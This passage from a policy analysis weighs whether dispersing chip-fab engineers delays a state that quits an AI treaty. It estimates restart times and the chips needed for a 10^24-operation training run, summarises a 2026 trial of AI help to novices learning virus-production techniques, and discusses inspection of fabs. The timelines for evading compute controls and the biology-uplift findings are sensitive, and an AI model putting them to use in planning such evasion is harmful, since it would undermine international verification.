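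The number of correction rounds is the weakest guess. At Benkard's rate of forgetting for aircraft production, a team would keep about 8% of its experience after five years without practice, so its first units would take about 2.2 times as much labour as before. That is close to the ratio of five rounds to two, but aircraft assembly may be a poor guide to chips. The practised team might also do worse than the table assumes. Yongbyon's veterans could not teach their successors how to make fuel for a new type of reactor, and engineers who had made only older chips for five years might have lost some of the skills the advanced process needs.

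Other governments would care more about the first usable chips than about full output. If the toolmakers still help, the practised team would produce those chips after nine months and the new team after 15, so dispersing the engineers would add a delay of only six months. Even a badly run fab might make 10,000 large AI chips a month. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 10,000 Nvidia H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in both treaties, in a little over a day.

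If the state still had 10,000 working AI chips when it left the agreement, it would not need the fab. Dispersing engineers therefore delays the state only if its chips have been removed under the agreement or have worn out.

### Whether AI could replace the missing engineers

A new team might get help from AI models. The best test of whether AI can teach hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials to use.

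The AI group did no better at completing all three core tasks, the trial's main measure. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

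Judging by the participants' records, the benefit may have been small because the models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning, although their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were useful. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things.

Models have become much stronger since then. By late 2026, the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they make fewer errors from not knowing enough about sequences and reagents. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current model, but better evidence that good answers from a model do not automatically lead to good lab work.

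Fabs may suit AI better than biology laboratories do, because machines do most of the handling and record what they did. In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the toolmaker Lam Research reported in *Nature* on a contest between engineers and optimisation software to find the settings for a simulated etching step. The engineers did better early on, when the right settings could have been almost anywhere, while the software did better close to the target, where small adjustments mattered. Letting an expert start and the software finish cost half as much as using the expert alone.

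A fab that restarts with its old settings begins close to the target, where software already performed well in 2023. If the machines have drifted far during five idle years, the engineers are back in the early stage, where experience mattered most. A simulation also leaves out the worn seals and impure gases that cause many real faults.

AI would probably replace more of the work of yield and process engineers, who mostly analyse data, than of technicians, who repair machines. If AI halved the new team's training to six months and cut its correction rounds from five to three, a restart with the toolmakers' help would take 18 months instead of 30. That is only three months longer than the practised team needs without AI. AI could not supply a missing mirror or a toolmaker's confidential service data.

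An AI agreement would also affect this help. Both draft treaties let people keep using existing models, so a state that left after five years would have at least the models that existed when the agreement began. The later governments sign, the better those models will be and the less dispersing engineers will achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that highly capable AI might open up other ways to make chips, which would weaken controls on today's fabs. A fab's process data would also become more sensitive, because a capable model could turn old records into advice. Negotiators might then want to seal those records during a shutdown, but the nuclear cases suggest that this would make it harder for inspectors to reconstruct past production.

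### Objections to controlling what engineers do

Controls on staff would restrict people who have done nothing wrong. The book's draft would monitor the whereabouts and employment of some researchers. Scher and colleagues' version mentions only employment, which is less intrusive but could still discourage someone from changing jobs or moving abroad. Defenders can reply that governments have already limited where some specialists may work, as the American rule on Chinese fabs did. A fair system would restrict particular jobs rather than nationalities and would compensate people for lost opportunities. The Dutch rules on Iranian students failed in court because they restricted people by nationality. Even a fair system would burden staff, and the case for it is weak wherever controlling the machines would achieve the same delay.

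Chipmakers would object that foreign inspectors might learn their secrets. An inspector who spent years in a TSMC fab could pick up the know-how that China has paid former employees to bring. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests using neutral third parties and sharing data in ways that reveal only what a check requires. The paper is about checking whether anyone has tampered with a chip, but the same methods could show what a fab makes. It also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

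Another solution is to keep inspectors out of the clean room. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. Chip inspectors could count outgoing wafers and take a few chips apart elsewhere. This would keep the machine settings secret, but it would make it harder to interview staff, and inspectors would miss anything that left by another route.

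The most basic objection is that nobody can inspect what people know, but an agreement can instead monitor what they need in order to use that knowledge. The JCPOA did this with centrifuge makers by counting rotors, which worked until Iran removed the cameras. An advanced fab is much harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop and depends on machines from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years to come.

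They expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because smaller and simpler fabs would then be enough. Engineers who know how to get good results from old machines would become more important, and inspectors would have fewer large objects to count.
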